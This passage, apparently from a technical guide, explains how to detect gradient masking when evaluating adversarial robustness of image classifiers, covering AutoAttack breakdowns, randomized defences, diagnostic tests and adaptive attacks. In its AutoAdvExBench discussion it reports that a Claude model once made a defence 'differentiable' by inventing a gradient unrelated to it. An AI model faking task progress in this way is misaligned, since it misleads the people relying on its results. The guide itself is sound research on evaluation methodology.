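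The recipe therefore misleads only readers who look at the combined figure alone, since the breakdown shows Square Attack more than 20 points ahead of the gradient-based attacks. The current software would also print two warnings, one for zero gradients and one for Square Attack's lead, but Croce and Hein added those a year after the exchange. To mislead someone who reads the breakdown, a defence has to weaken Square Attack too.

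Randomness can mask a model's weakness without changing any of its predictions. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random factor to defend against attacks that use only the model's scores. Suppose the factor for each query is drawn uniformly between 1 and 10, and Square Attack has measured a true margin of 2.0 when the factor was 1. An image with a true margin of 1.8 is better for the attack, but it replaces the old one only if its own factor is below 1.11, which happens about 1% of the time.

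Averaging the scores over ten queries helps the attacker, but it doesn't overcome every randomised defence. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, Square Attack with averaging succeeded on 70% to 80% of the images protected by three other randomised defences, but *Random Logit Scaling* reports that its method still cut the success rate by at least about 45%. If one factor multiplies all the logits, an attacker could cancel it by dividing the margin by the spread of the logits, as the DLR loss does, but AutoAttack's version of Square Attack doesn't do this.

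### A smooth front end that hides the gradient

RobustBench would reject a rounding layer because its gradients are zero. But in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa masked gradients using only ordinary, differentiable components. They placed a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The network is a stack of convolutions with a skip connection, which passes the image through unchanged so that the convolutions only have to add a correction. Designers normally use skip connections to help gradients flow.

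They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, for at most one epoch at a learning rate of about one millionth. The front end therefore barely changes the image, and the network keeps its accuracy on unaltered images. The recipe worked every time they tried it, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with convolutional networks and vision transformers (ViT).

The table gives accuracy in percent, with ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Zero-order PGD estimates the gradient from the scores by changing groups of pixels by a small but finite amount. In the last column, the attacker uses the classifier's own gradient and ignores the front end.

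| Network with front end | Unaltered | PGD | APGD and FAB-T | Square Attack | Zero-order PGD | PGD ignoring the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68 | 65 | 48 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 84 | 80 | 59 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70 | 68 | 28 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
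| ImageNet, ViT | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 62 | 0 |

These figures come from 500 images per CIFAR dataset and 200 for ImageNet, so some are uncertain by up to 9 points. The pattern is still too strong to be due to chance.

Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults and concluded that the front end itself masks the gradient. A function can stay close to its input and still have a misleading slope. For example, x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign 47% of the time. A finite change to x averages over these oscillations. Something similar may happen in the front end, since zero-order PGD works on the CIFAR networks although true gradients fail. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, zero-order PGD is weaker than standard PGD. It left a ResNet-18 with 53% accuracy, while standard PGD left it with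 42%.

Anyone who saw these breakdowns would suspect masking, because Square Attack is the strongest of the suite's attacks on every network.

### Adding a random choice between networks

Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such networks into an ensemble that picks one at random for each prediction or gradient. (Elsewhere they speak of mixing the networks with random weights. Either way, the scores change from query to query.) Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 separate the effect of the front end from that of the randomness:

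| Model | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0 | 1 |
| One network with a front end | 88 | 1 |
| Random ensemble of ordinary networks | 2 | 76 |
| Random ensemble of networks with front ends | 89 | 74 |

The front end stops PGD, and the random choice stops Square Attack. Both attacks fail on the last model, which follows Tramèr's recipe without producing any zero gradients. That model kept 70% accuracy against APGD with averaged gradients followed by Square Attack, but only 3% against an attacker who ignored the front ends.

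The random choice defeats Square Attack because the search compares scores from different networks. Suppose the margins of the three networks on an image are 4, 3 and 1. Once the search has measured the margin of 1, it rejects any change that helps only against the other two networks. It mostly attacks the weakest network and stops when it fools that one. The suite then classifies the altered image again, and two times out of three the random choice selects a different network.

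This mechanism predicts roughly the right accuracy. If Square Attack fooled exactly one network on every image, a single repeat check would leave 61% accuracy (two thirds of the original 92%). The public code makes one check inside the attack and the suite makes another. To pass both, an image must draw the fooled network twice, which would leave 82% accuracy. The measured 76% lies between these values. An exception occurred on ImageNet, where Square Attack left an ensemble of ordinary ResNet-18s with only 2% accuracy.

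Randomness alone doesn't defeat the whole suite. Boytsov and colleagues built randomized ensembles from three different architectures, all adversarially trained and without front ends. Depending on the training ε, the individual networks averaged 30%, 47% and 52% accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the corresponding ensembles to 29%, 42% and 47%, so it remained effective despite the random choice when the gradients were sound.

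The most misleading results come from adding a front end to a classifier that is already adversarially trained. This table shows cumulative accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column uses adversarial examples that APGD made for the classifier without its front end. The ensemble evaluations used untargeted APGD on the DLR loss instead of APGD-T and did not include FAB-T.

| Model (ε used in training) | Unaltered | After APGD-CE | After APGD on DLR | After FAB-T | After Square Attack | Transferred examples |
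|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network (2/255) | 95.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Ensemble (2/255) | 94.4 | 93.8 | 92.4 | – | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| One network (8/255) | 84.8 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 60.8 | 43.6 |
| Ensemble (8/255) | 84.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – | 80.2 | 45.2 |

Square Attack lowers the single network's accuracy in the first row by 51 points, but lowers the matching ensemble's by only 1.6 points, or 8 of 500 images. On a randomized model, a few images can switch between correct and incorrect classification by chance. The rand version of AutoAttack leaves out Square Attack, so an evaluator using it would see only 93.8% and 92.4%.

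The remaining clue is an implausibly high accuracy, but not every masked model has one. An accuracy of 90.8% is hard to believe when the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at the time had 71.1%. The best ensembles built from ordinary classifiers, however, kept 74% on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet, which could pass for new records. Against an attacker who ignored the front ends, their accuracy was 5%, 3% and 0%.

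### Why the order changes on random models

Randomness also changes the ranking of the attacks when the gradients work. Croce and Hein report these figures for JEM-10, from the same family as the JEM-0 classifier in the previous section, at ε = 8/255:

| Unaltered | APGD-CE | APGD on untargeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.99 | 11.69 | 15.88 | 63.07 | 79.32 | 9.92 |

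Cross-entropy works better than the untargeted DLR loss here, as it does on the other randomized models that Croce and Hein tested. Adversarial examples from FAB and Square Attack tend to lie close to the decision boundary, which makes them fragile.

Fragile boundary points don't fully explain FAB's result. Croce and Hein made all these adversarial examples on JEM-0 and reused them on JEM-10. Accuracy on FAB's examples fell from 66.48% on JEM-0 to 63.07% on JEM-10, but it should have risen if the extra randomness had undone FAB's perturbations. JEM-10's lower accuracy on unaltered images accounts for only about half of the drop.

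Square Attack's weakness on randomised models is more consistent. On a randomised ensemble by Wang and colleagues, APGD-CE lowered accuracy from 82.39% to 48.81%, but Square Attack lowered it only to 78.61%. Croce and Hein had already adapted Square Attack to average each measurement over 20 runs, although they also cut the search to 1,000 steps.

We would take a wide gap between Square Attack and APGD as a sign of reliable gradients on a deterministic network, but on a random model the gap may appear only because noise made Square Attack fail. JEM-10 has such a gap and usable gradients, but we couldn't have inferred from the gap alone that the gradients were usable.

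### Counting one lucky miss as success

AutoAttack's public code is also flawed for randomized models because it accepts an altered image after a single misclassification. In their own experiments, Croce and Hein ran the model five times on each candidate image and kept the one it misclassified most often.

Suppose APGD-CE finds a version of an image that the model gets wrong in 30% of runs, and the next attack would find one that it gets wrong in 90%. If the model misclassifies the APGD-CE version in the single check, the suite marks the image as broken and never runs the better attack on it. Averaged over the possible outcomes of the two checks, the model classifies the saved version correctly about 34% of the time, compared with 10% if the suite had kept the better version.

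Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, found this flaw while testing defences that add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. Their correction, the 20-run check mentioned earlier, keeps the candidate with the lowest accuracy. For CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm, they report these robust accuracies:

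| Defence | Rand version, original code | Rand version, corrected | 20-step PGD, 10 gradients averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11 | 56.25 | 55.96 |
| DDPM purification | 57.81 | 46.88 | 48.63 |
| DDIM purification | 50.20 | 40.62 | 44.73 |

The correction makes the suite slow. On the DDPM defence the corrected version took nearly 25 hours, five times as long as PGD.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure and used the rand version for its main evaluation. Liu and colleagues give DiffPure's claimed accuracy as 70.64%. Selection explains only part of the difference between this figure and 56%, and the gradients may explain another part. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports 74.38% for DiffPure when the attacker differentiates through the purification with the memory-saving adjoint method, and 46.84% with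 a surrogate process and a different step size. If both attacks in the rand version use poor gradients, the two resulting accuracies can agree and still be far too high.

A single check can also make a model look less robust than it is. In the example above, the model has only a 7% chance of surviving both checks, so the logged accuracy would be below the 10% that the best altered version really leaves. *DiffAttack* (2023) notes that one misclassification doesn't show that an adversarial example works reliably. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that rechecking saved examples from DiffAttack gave substantially higher robust accuracy than the original figures. It therefore gives accuracy for one run of the defence and for 50. For one defence, the recheck takes 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes to repeat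 the attack.

### A defence on which the first two attacks did most of the work

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, classifies them from several layers of the network, and combines the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax. During development, they often ran only APGD-CE and APGD-T because these two attacks caused most of the loss of accuracy. The same two attacks cause nearly all of the loss on the adversarially trained networks described earlier, so this pattern would not have alerted anyone to masking. They used the full suite for more thorough tests and the rand version for the final tests.

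Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the model with the published code and repeated the AutoAttack evaluation. They then built stronger attacks in stages, with these results on 100 images at ε = 8/255 (in percent):

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
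| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result from this attack and a separate one based on APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on that modified model, and tested them on the original. CrossMax first shifts the scores so that they are comparable across layers and classes. For each class, it then returns the third-highest score among the layers. Suppose five layers give a class the shifted scores 0, −1.0, −1.4, −1.5 and −3.0. CrossMax returns −1.4, so apart from the shifts, the gradient comes only from the layer that produced this score. If the attack raises that score above −1.0, the layer that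 scored −1.0 now supplies the output, and the gradient changes abruptly.

Randomness was the other cause. In tests on 32 images, accuracy kept falling until the attack averaged about 100 gradients per step, whereas AutoAttack's rand version averages 20.

The defence was also reassuring because, when an attacker changed a blank image until the model called it a cat, the result had cat-like features. Robust networks often behave like this, but evidently some fragile ones do too.

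An earlier version of the study, titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, contained a bug, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages and measured ε from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could far exceed the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version, in which a separate script checks the saved images against the original defence.

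### The usual order in a 2026 defence

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, from September 2026, describes an image classifier built from artificial oscillators that influence one another. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another and then learns to classify. The oscillators start in random states, so its predictions are random too. These are its results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with those of the same architecture without the predictive training:

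| Test | With predictive training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.81 | 84.99 |
| Square Attack | 81.81 | – |
| AutoAttack, rand version | 76.63 | 64.98 |
| Examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59 | 67.05 |

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, who designed the network, point out that its accuracy is higher under Square Attack than under AutoAttack. They say this order is expected when gradients are informative, and that the opposite order is a classic sign of masking.

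With predictive training, the transferred examples broke more images than AutoAttack did with full access, even though PGD made them for a different network without any information about the oscillators. AutoAttack must therefore have missed successful attacks on at least about 6% of the test images. Without predictive training, AutoAttack was the stronger test by 2 points, which would be expected if the gradients were more reliable there. Predictive training therefore improves accuracy by 11.7 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.5 points on transferred examples. Part of the apparent gain in robustness may come from gradients that became harder to follow.

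Square Attack's weak result may simply be due to noise, because the network is random and Habibi and colleagues don't mention averaging for this attack. They also trained a version with a fixed starting state, which kept 76.81% accuracy in their evaluation. High accuracy under Square Attack on that version would be more informative, since noise could not explain it.

Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack's figure isn't a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it. The transferred examples show that the usual order can appear even when the gradient-based attacks have missed many adversarial examples. They don't show that the defence is worthless, because it keeps 70.59% accuracy against the transferred examples.

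### How much the usual order is worth

Including Square Attack in the suite guards against gradient masking only if the attack reliably breaks networks with masked gradients. Of the twelve irregular CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's list, it was the strongest attack on just one, the k-winners-take-all network. Some evaluators nonetheless treat its inclusion as a safeguard. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results because the suite includes an attack that needs no gradients.

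A result in which Square Attack is the strongest attack therefore deserves much more weight than one in which it isn't. Suppose someone tests 200 defences, 100 with masked gradients and 100 without, and Square Attack is the strongest on 30 of the masked ones and 2 of the others. These numbers are invented, but they reflect how often the attack fails. The chance that a defence has masked gradients rises from 50% to 94% (30 of 32) if Square Attack is the strongest, but falls only to 42% (70 of 168) if it isn't.

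Square Attack beating the gradient-based attacks is therefore good evidence of masking, unless its lead is small and the dataset is MNIST. The usual order, with the gradient-based attacks ahead, is evidence against masking only if there is a separate reason to think Square Attack would have succeeded on a masked version of the same network, and for a random model there usually isn't one.

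## Tests to run after a suspicious breakdown

If a breakdown looks suspicious, the evaluator has to find out whether the surviving images have adversarial examples that all four attacks missed. The first tests below take minutes, and the last can take weeks. Any of them can confirm masking by finding such examples. None can completely rule out masking, but each can rule out one explanation for the odd figures. Most need only the surviving images, since the suite has already broken the rest.

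### Check the logits, then divide them

The evaluator should first confirm that the model returns logits. If AutoAttack prints a warning that the model may be returning probabilities, the evaluator should remove the final softmax layer and repeat the whole run. Taking logarithms of the probabilities isn't a full substitute, because it can't recover values that have rounded to zero.

The next test is to divide the logits by a constant and rerun APGD-CE, as Croce and Hein did for the Atzmon network. The constant should reduce the correct class's typical logit lead to about 1, so 200 or 300 would work for a median lead of 240. APGD-CE is the fastest of the four attacks, so there is time to try several constants.

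If accuracy under APGD-CE falls by ten points or more after the logits are rescaled, saturation had been preventing the attack from finding adversarial examples. A two-point drop is weak evidence of saturation, because rescaling caused a drop of that size on a TRADES network whose gradient doesn't vanish. If accuracy stays the same, saturation isn't the cause, but the gradients may still be misleading. Saturation alone rarely makes the combined AutoAttack accuracy wrong, because APGD-T and FAB-T don't use the softmax.

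Another useful test is to count, for each class, the images whose cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* did this for a three-layer network trained on clear-cut ballot bubbles. On the first step of PGD, the gradient was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and for none of the 500 empty ones, so a test on empty bubbles alone would have missed the fault.

On recent NVIDIA hardware, PyTorch by default computes convolutions in a format that keeps 10 binary digits after the leading 1 instead of 23, which can make zero gradients more common. Running the attack with 64-bit numbers also tests for saturation, because the probability of the correct class then rounds to 1 only at a logit lead of about 37, and the other probabilities reach zero only at about 745.

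### Raise ε until the attack has to succeed

With colour values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 255/255 allows every possible image. The attacker can replace any test image with one that the network assigns to another class, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero. Even at 128/255, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network assigns this grey to one class, so true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%.

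Plain PGD on about 100 images is enough. It should start from the original image, because a random starting point within such a large ε is mostly noise, which the network may misclassify even without gradient steps.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports this test for two versions of an undefended ResNet-20, using 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. These are the robust accuracies at ε = 255/255, in percent:

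| Attack | Trained on varied marks | Trained on clear-cut bubbles |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 16.6 | 100.0 |
| PGD with momentum, cross-entropy | 16.6 | 100.0 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 64.4 | 100.0 |
| APGD, numerator of the DLR loss | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first network kept over 16% accuracy under two iterative attacks with no effective limit on perturbation size, and 64.4% under APGD. Changing the loss fixed the evaluation. APGD using only the numerator of the DLR loss reduced all twelve networks in the study to 0% accuracy at the same ε.

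If images survive an unlimited attack, the attack is faulty, but its result at the usual ε may still be right. With cross-entropy, APGD failed the unlimited test on five of the twelve networks. On four of these five, the better loss changed accuracy at ε = 8/255 by at most 0.1 points. On the fifth, the ResNet-20 trained on varied marks, cross-entropy gave an accuracy of 30.4% when the correct figure was 0%.

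A model can pass the unlimited test even when the attack overestimates its robustness at the original ε. APGD with cross-entropy reduced the accuracy of Twins, a vision transformer trained on the varied marks, to 0% at 255/255. At 4/255, the same attack left 24.3% accuracy, while the better loss left 1.1%. The evaluator should therefore rerun the attack with another loss at the original ε, whatever the unlimited test shows.

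### Look for faults in the attack run

High accuracy can also result from a badly run attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic checks, each with a remedy:

| Indicator | When it reports a failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the faulty component in the backward pass |
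| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average | Average over the model's randomness or over nearby points |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that the model gets right | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten iterations contribute 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | Use more iterations or a larger step |
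| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Use a better substitute, or a loss that covers the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues check the first two on a small sample before the main attack, since either fault would make a full run useless. They check the next three after the main attack, and try the unlimited attack only if the main one still fails for no visible reason.

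Silent success, where an attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't adversarial, has been found in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. An evaluator who compares AutoAttack with a library's PGD should check which image the PGD code returns.

Some of the thresholds need care. The second indicator reports a failure if the loss is 0.50 and changes by 0.06 on average, a variation of 12%. It also reports one if a loss of 0.0010 changes by 0.0002, although that change may be harmless on a confident network. APGD shrinks its own steps, so its loss may level off near the end only because the steps have become tiny. The absence of an "incomplete optimisation" report is therefore weaker evidence of convergence for APGD than for PGD with a fixed step.

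Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may lower the accuracy even if no indicator detects a failure. They compare this to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### Give Square Attack a larger budget

A longer Square Attack run can find adversarial examples that the other three attacks miss because the model's gradients are useless. Raising the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries lets the search finish its schedule and reach its smallest squares, and each restart begins from new random stripes.

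Croce and Hein lowered the k-winners-take-all network's robust accuracy from 20.44% to 8.0% by using 10,000 queries and ten restarts. The standard error for their sample of 500 images is about 1.2 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. Even 8.0% was too high, since the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

The larger run allows 20 times as many queries per surviving image. At the speed Melis and colleagues measured on their WideResNet, it would take about 35 seconds per image, or nearly five hours for 500. A random sample of 100 surviving images is usually enough for a first answer.

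A model's accuracy under Square Attack alone normally falls somewhat with more queries, so a drop isn't a warning by itself. The important figure is how many images Square breaks that survived APGD-T and FAB-T. If it breaks a tenth of these survivors on CIFAR-10, the gradient-based attacks have missed many adversarial examples. If it breaks none of 300 randomly chosen survivors, then at most about 1% of all survivors are vulnerable to the same search, at 95% confidence. They may still be vulnerable to a different attack, especially if the model is randomized or rounds its scores.

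### Transfer examples from another network

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, so the evaluator can attack a second network with reliable gradients and test the altered images on the suspect model. This takes little time if a suitable second network already exists. A good choice is the suspect model without the component under suspicion, which is how Boytsov and colleagues showed that their front ends masked gradients.

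If the model misclassifies a transferred image within ε of a test point that survived the suite, the suite missed an adversarial example for that point. If accuracy on transferred images is lower than under the full suite, gradient masking is very likely. If few images transfer, the two networks may be too different, so little can be concluded about the model from this result.

AutoAttack is a poor tool for making these images because, as Pintor and colleagues point out, it returns the original image whenever it fails on the source. Suppose the source has 50% robust accuracy, so half of the returned images are unaltered. If the target correctly classifies 90% of the unaltered images and 20% of the altered ones, its measured accuracy is 55%, and 45 of those 55 points come from unaltered images. It is better to run APGD directly and keep the highest-loss image for every test point, even if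 the source still classifies it correctly.

### Replace the steps that block the gradient

Athalye and colleagues broke thermometer encoding by using a smooth substitute for it, but only when computing the gradient. This method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), also suits other steps with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. If the step returns an image similar to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged. In PyTorch this takes two lines:

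```python
cleaned = defence(x)
logits = network(x + (cleaned - x).detach())
```

The two copies of `x` cancel, so the network receives the cleaned image, apart from tiny rounding differences. But `detach` excludes the part in brackets from the gradient calculation, so only the derivative of `x` remains. The evaluator should still test the final images on the original model.

A poor substitute can leave much of the masking in place. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, compared the identity with two small convolutional networks that they trained to imitate the blocked step. They report these robust accuracies under 50 iterations of APGD-CE:

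| Substitute | Thermometer encoding | JPEG compression and Reverse Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 18.5 | 9.6 |
| One convolution, one pixel wide | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Two convolutions with a ReLU between them | 3.7 | 14.9 |

Thermometer encoding is nonlinear, so the substitute with a ReLU approximates it best. JPEG compression changes the image only slightly, and the identity function worked best as its substitute. Yao and colleagues suspect that the trained substitutes overfitted.

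If accuracy falls sharply with any substitute, the blocked step was masking the gradient. If accuracy stays high with several substitutes, this step is probably not the main cause, though another step may be. The second defence in the table also contains Reverse Sigmoid, a component that obscures the gradient at the output. When Yao and colleagues added both components to a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.27% even with BPDA. Their own search lowered it to 5.24%, mainly because it removed Reverse Sigmoid from the model under attack.

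### Write an attack for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works. Its designer may retune an ordinary attack, replace or remove components, or choose a new loss. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences this way, using nine different losses. The designers of all 13 had already tried adaptive attacks, so a model that survives one may still fail against a more thorough attempt.

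Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of *AutoAdvExBench*, divide the work into four stages. The evaluator can check each one before starting the next:

1. Run the defence on unaltered images and reproduce its published accuracy.
2. Make the whole computation differentiable.
3. Take a single gradient step and confirm that it lowers accuracy.
4. Extend this to many steps, which should lower accuracy further.

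If the third stage fails, the gradient probably points in a useless direction, and more iterations won't help. The evaluator should return to the second stage. The code is usually a better guide than the paper, which may describe the defence imperfectly.

### How far software can do this

Yao and colleagues automated part of the search in 2021. Their program first tries removing or replacing components of the defended classifier and keeps the version on which APGD-CE works best. It then tests 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, discards the weakest three quarters, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one combination is left. It chooses a second and third attack the same way, using only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

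"Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses" compares AutoAttack with a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence. On ten of the 24 defences tested, the program found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. The largest gain was on a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, where accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack and 26.87% under the program's sequence of eight attacks. On five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the program's results were within 0.1 percentage points of AutoAttack's, as one would expect if the networks' gradients are reliable.

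The search can also miss a model's weakness if each attack has too little time, even when its result is close to AutoAttack's. An adversarially trained defence by Xiao and colleagues had 64.91% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.56% after the normal search, but accuracy fell to 17.70% when Yao and colleagues allowed each attack up to 30 seconds per image. The longer search took about 26 hours instead of three.

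Later work has language models attack defences by writing and running their own code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) counts a defence as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. The best combination of models tested broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in real research code. On the real code, Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although the two did about equally well on the exercises.

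The preprint records how far an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got with 51 real implementations. It got 31 running, made 22 of them differentiable, achieved a useful single step on 13 and broke 11. In one case it made a defence "differentiable" by inventing a gradient unrelated to the defence. When the gradient was misleading, it never found the right fix. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have simplified some defences or used poor settings, so a success in their benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence is broken.

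These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 published methods, though the targets were language models, not image classifiers. An agent's success is easy to verify, but if the agent fails, the evaluator should check how far it got before drawing conclusions.

### An invented case, from breakdown to verdict

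Suppose the designers of a CIFAR-10 classifier put a "staircase" in front of an adversarially trained network. It moves every colour value close to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels. They use a smooth but very steep curve instead of true rounding, so the model is technically differentiable. On 1,000 test images at ε = 8/255, it has 86.0% accuracy without an attack and the following breakdown:

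| | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 71.2 | 66.5 | 84.9 | 55.3 |
| Cumulative accuracy | 71.2 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 52.0 |

The designers report 52.0% accuracy under AutoAttack as an improvement on the 48.3% for the network without the staircase. But Square Attack is the strongest of the four attacks and FAB-T rarely succeeds, which together suggest jumps in the model's output. AutoAttack warns about Square Attack's lead but not about zero gradients, because every image has a few colour values close enough to a step that their gradients don't round to zero.

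The evaluator runs the follow-up tests in order:

| Test | Result | Images still unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, standard version | – | 520 |
| APGD-CE with logits divided by 10 and by 100 | 71.0% and 71.3% accuracy, no new images broken | 520 |
| PGD at ε = 255/255 on 100 correctly classified images | 38 survive | 520 |
| Square Attack, 10,000 queries and ten restarts, on 100 random survivors | 45 broken | 475 |
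| Examples transferred from the network without the staircase | 56 broken | 419 |
| APGD-T with the identity in place of the staircase's derivative | 183 broken | 236 |
| Adaptive attack | 10 broken | 226 |

Dividing the logits has no effect, so saturation isn't the cause. The unlimited attack should have broken all 100 images but didn't, so PGD doesn't work properly on this model. The unlimited attack's result doesn't change the last column because its perturbations are far larger than 8/255.

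The longer Square Attack is the first test to prove that the 52.0% accuracy is too high. It breaks 45% of the surviving images sampled, so running it on all 520 survivors would probably leave accuracy near 29%. Replacing the staircase's derivative then shows that its gradient was the cause, because APGD-T succeeds on many more images with no other change.

A colour value matters only if it can reach another step, so the adaptive attack targets only values within eight levels of a threshold. It breaks only ten more images, so the evaluator stops there, although a better attack might exist.

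The staircase masks gradients, and the network's robust accuracy with it is at most 22.6%, less than half its robust accuracy without it. The staircase makes the network easier to attack because it magnifies small changes. It moves a colour value of 127 to about 109 and 128 to about 146, so a change of one level becomes a change of about 36.

If the last four tests had broken only a few images, the evaluator could have kept a figure close to 52%. The report should still mention the unusual breakdown and the failed unlimited attack, because both would remain unexplained.

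### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the evaluation and see which attacks the final figure depends on. A report should therefore contain:

- the accuracy on unaltered images, the individual and cumulative accuracy for each attack, and clear labels for which is which;
- the norm, ε, the number of test images, and how the evaluator chose them;
- the AutoAttack version (standard, plus, rand or custom), the release or commit of the code, and any changed settings;
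- the random seed, batch size, image order and number format;
- every warning that the suite printed, and whether the run could have triggered the Square Attack warning at all;
- each follow-up test with its budget, the number of images and the result, including tests that found nothing;
- the lowest accuracy found, counting an image as broken if any attack within ε succeeded on it.

The evaluator should publish the altered images. For a randomized model, the report also needs the number of runs per image and the rule for counting an image as broken.
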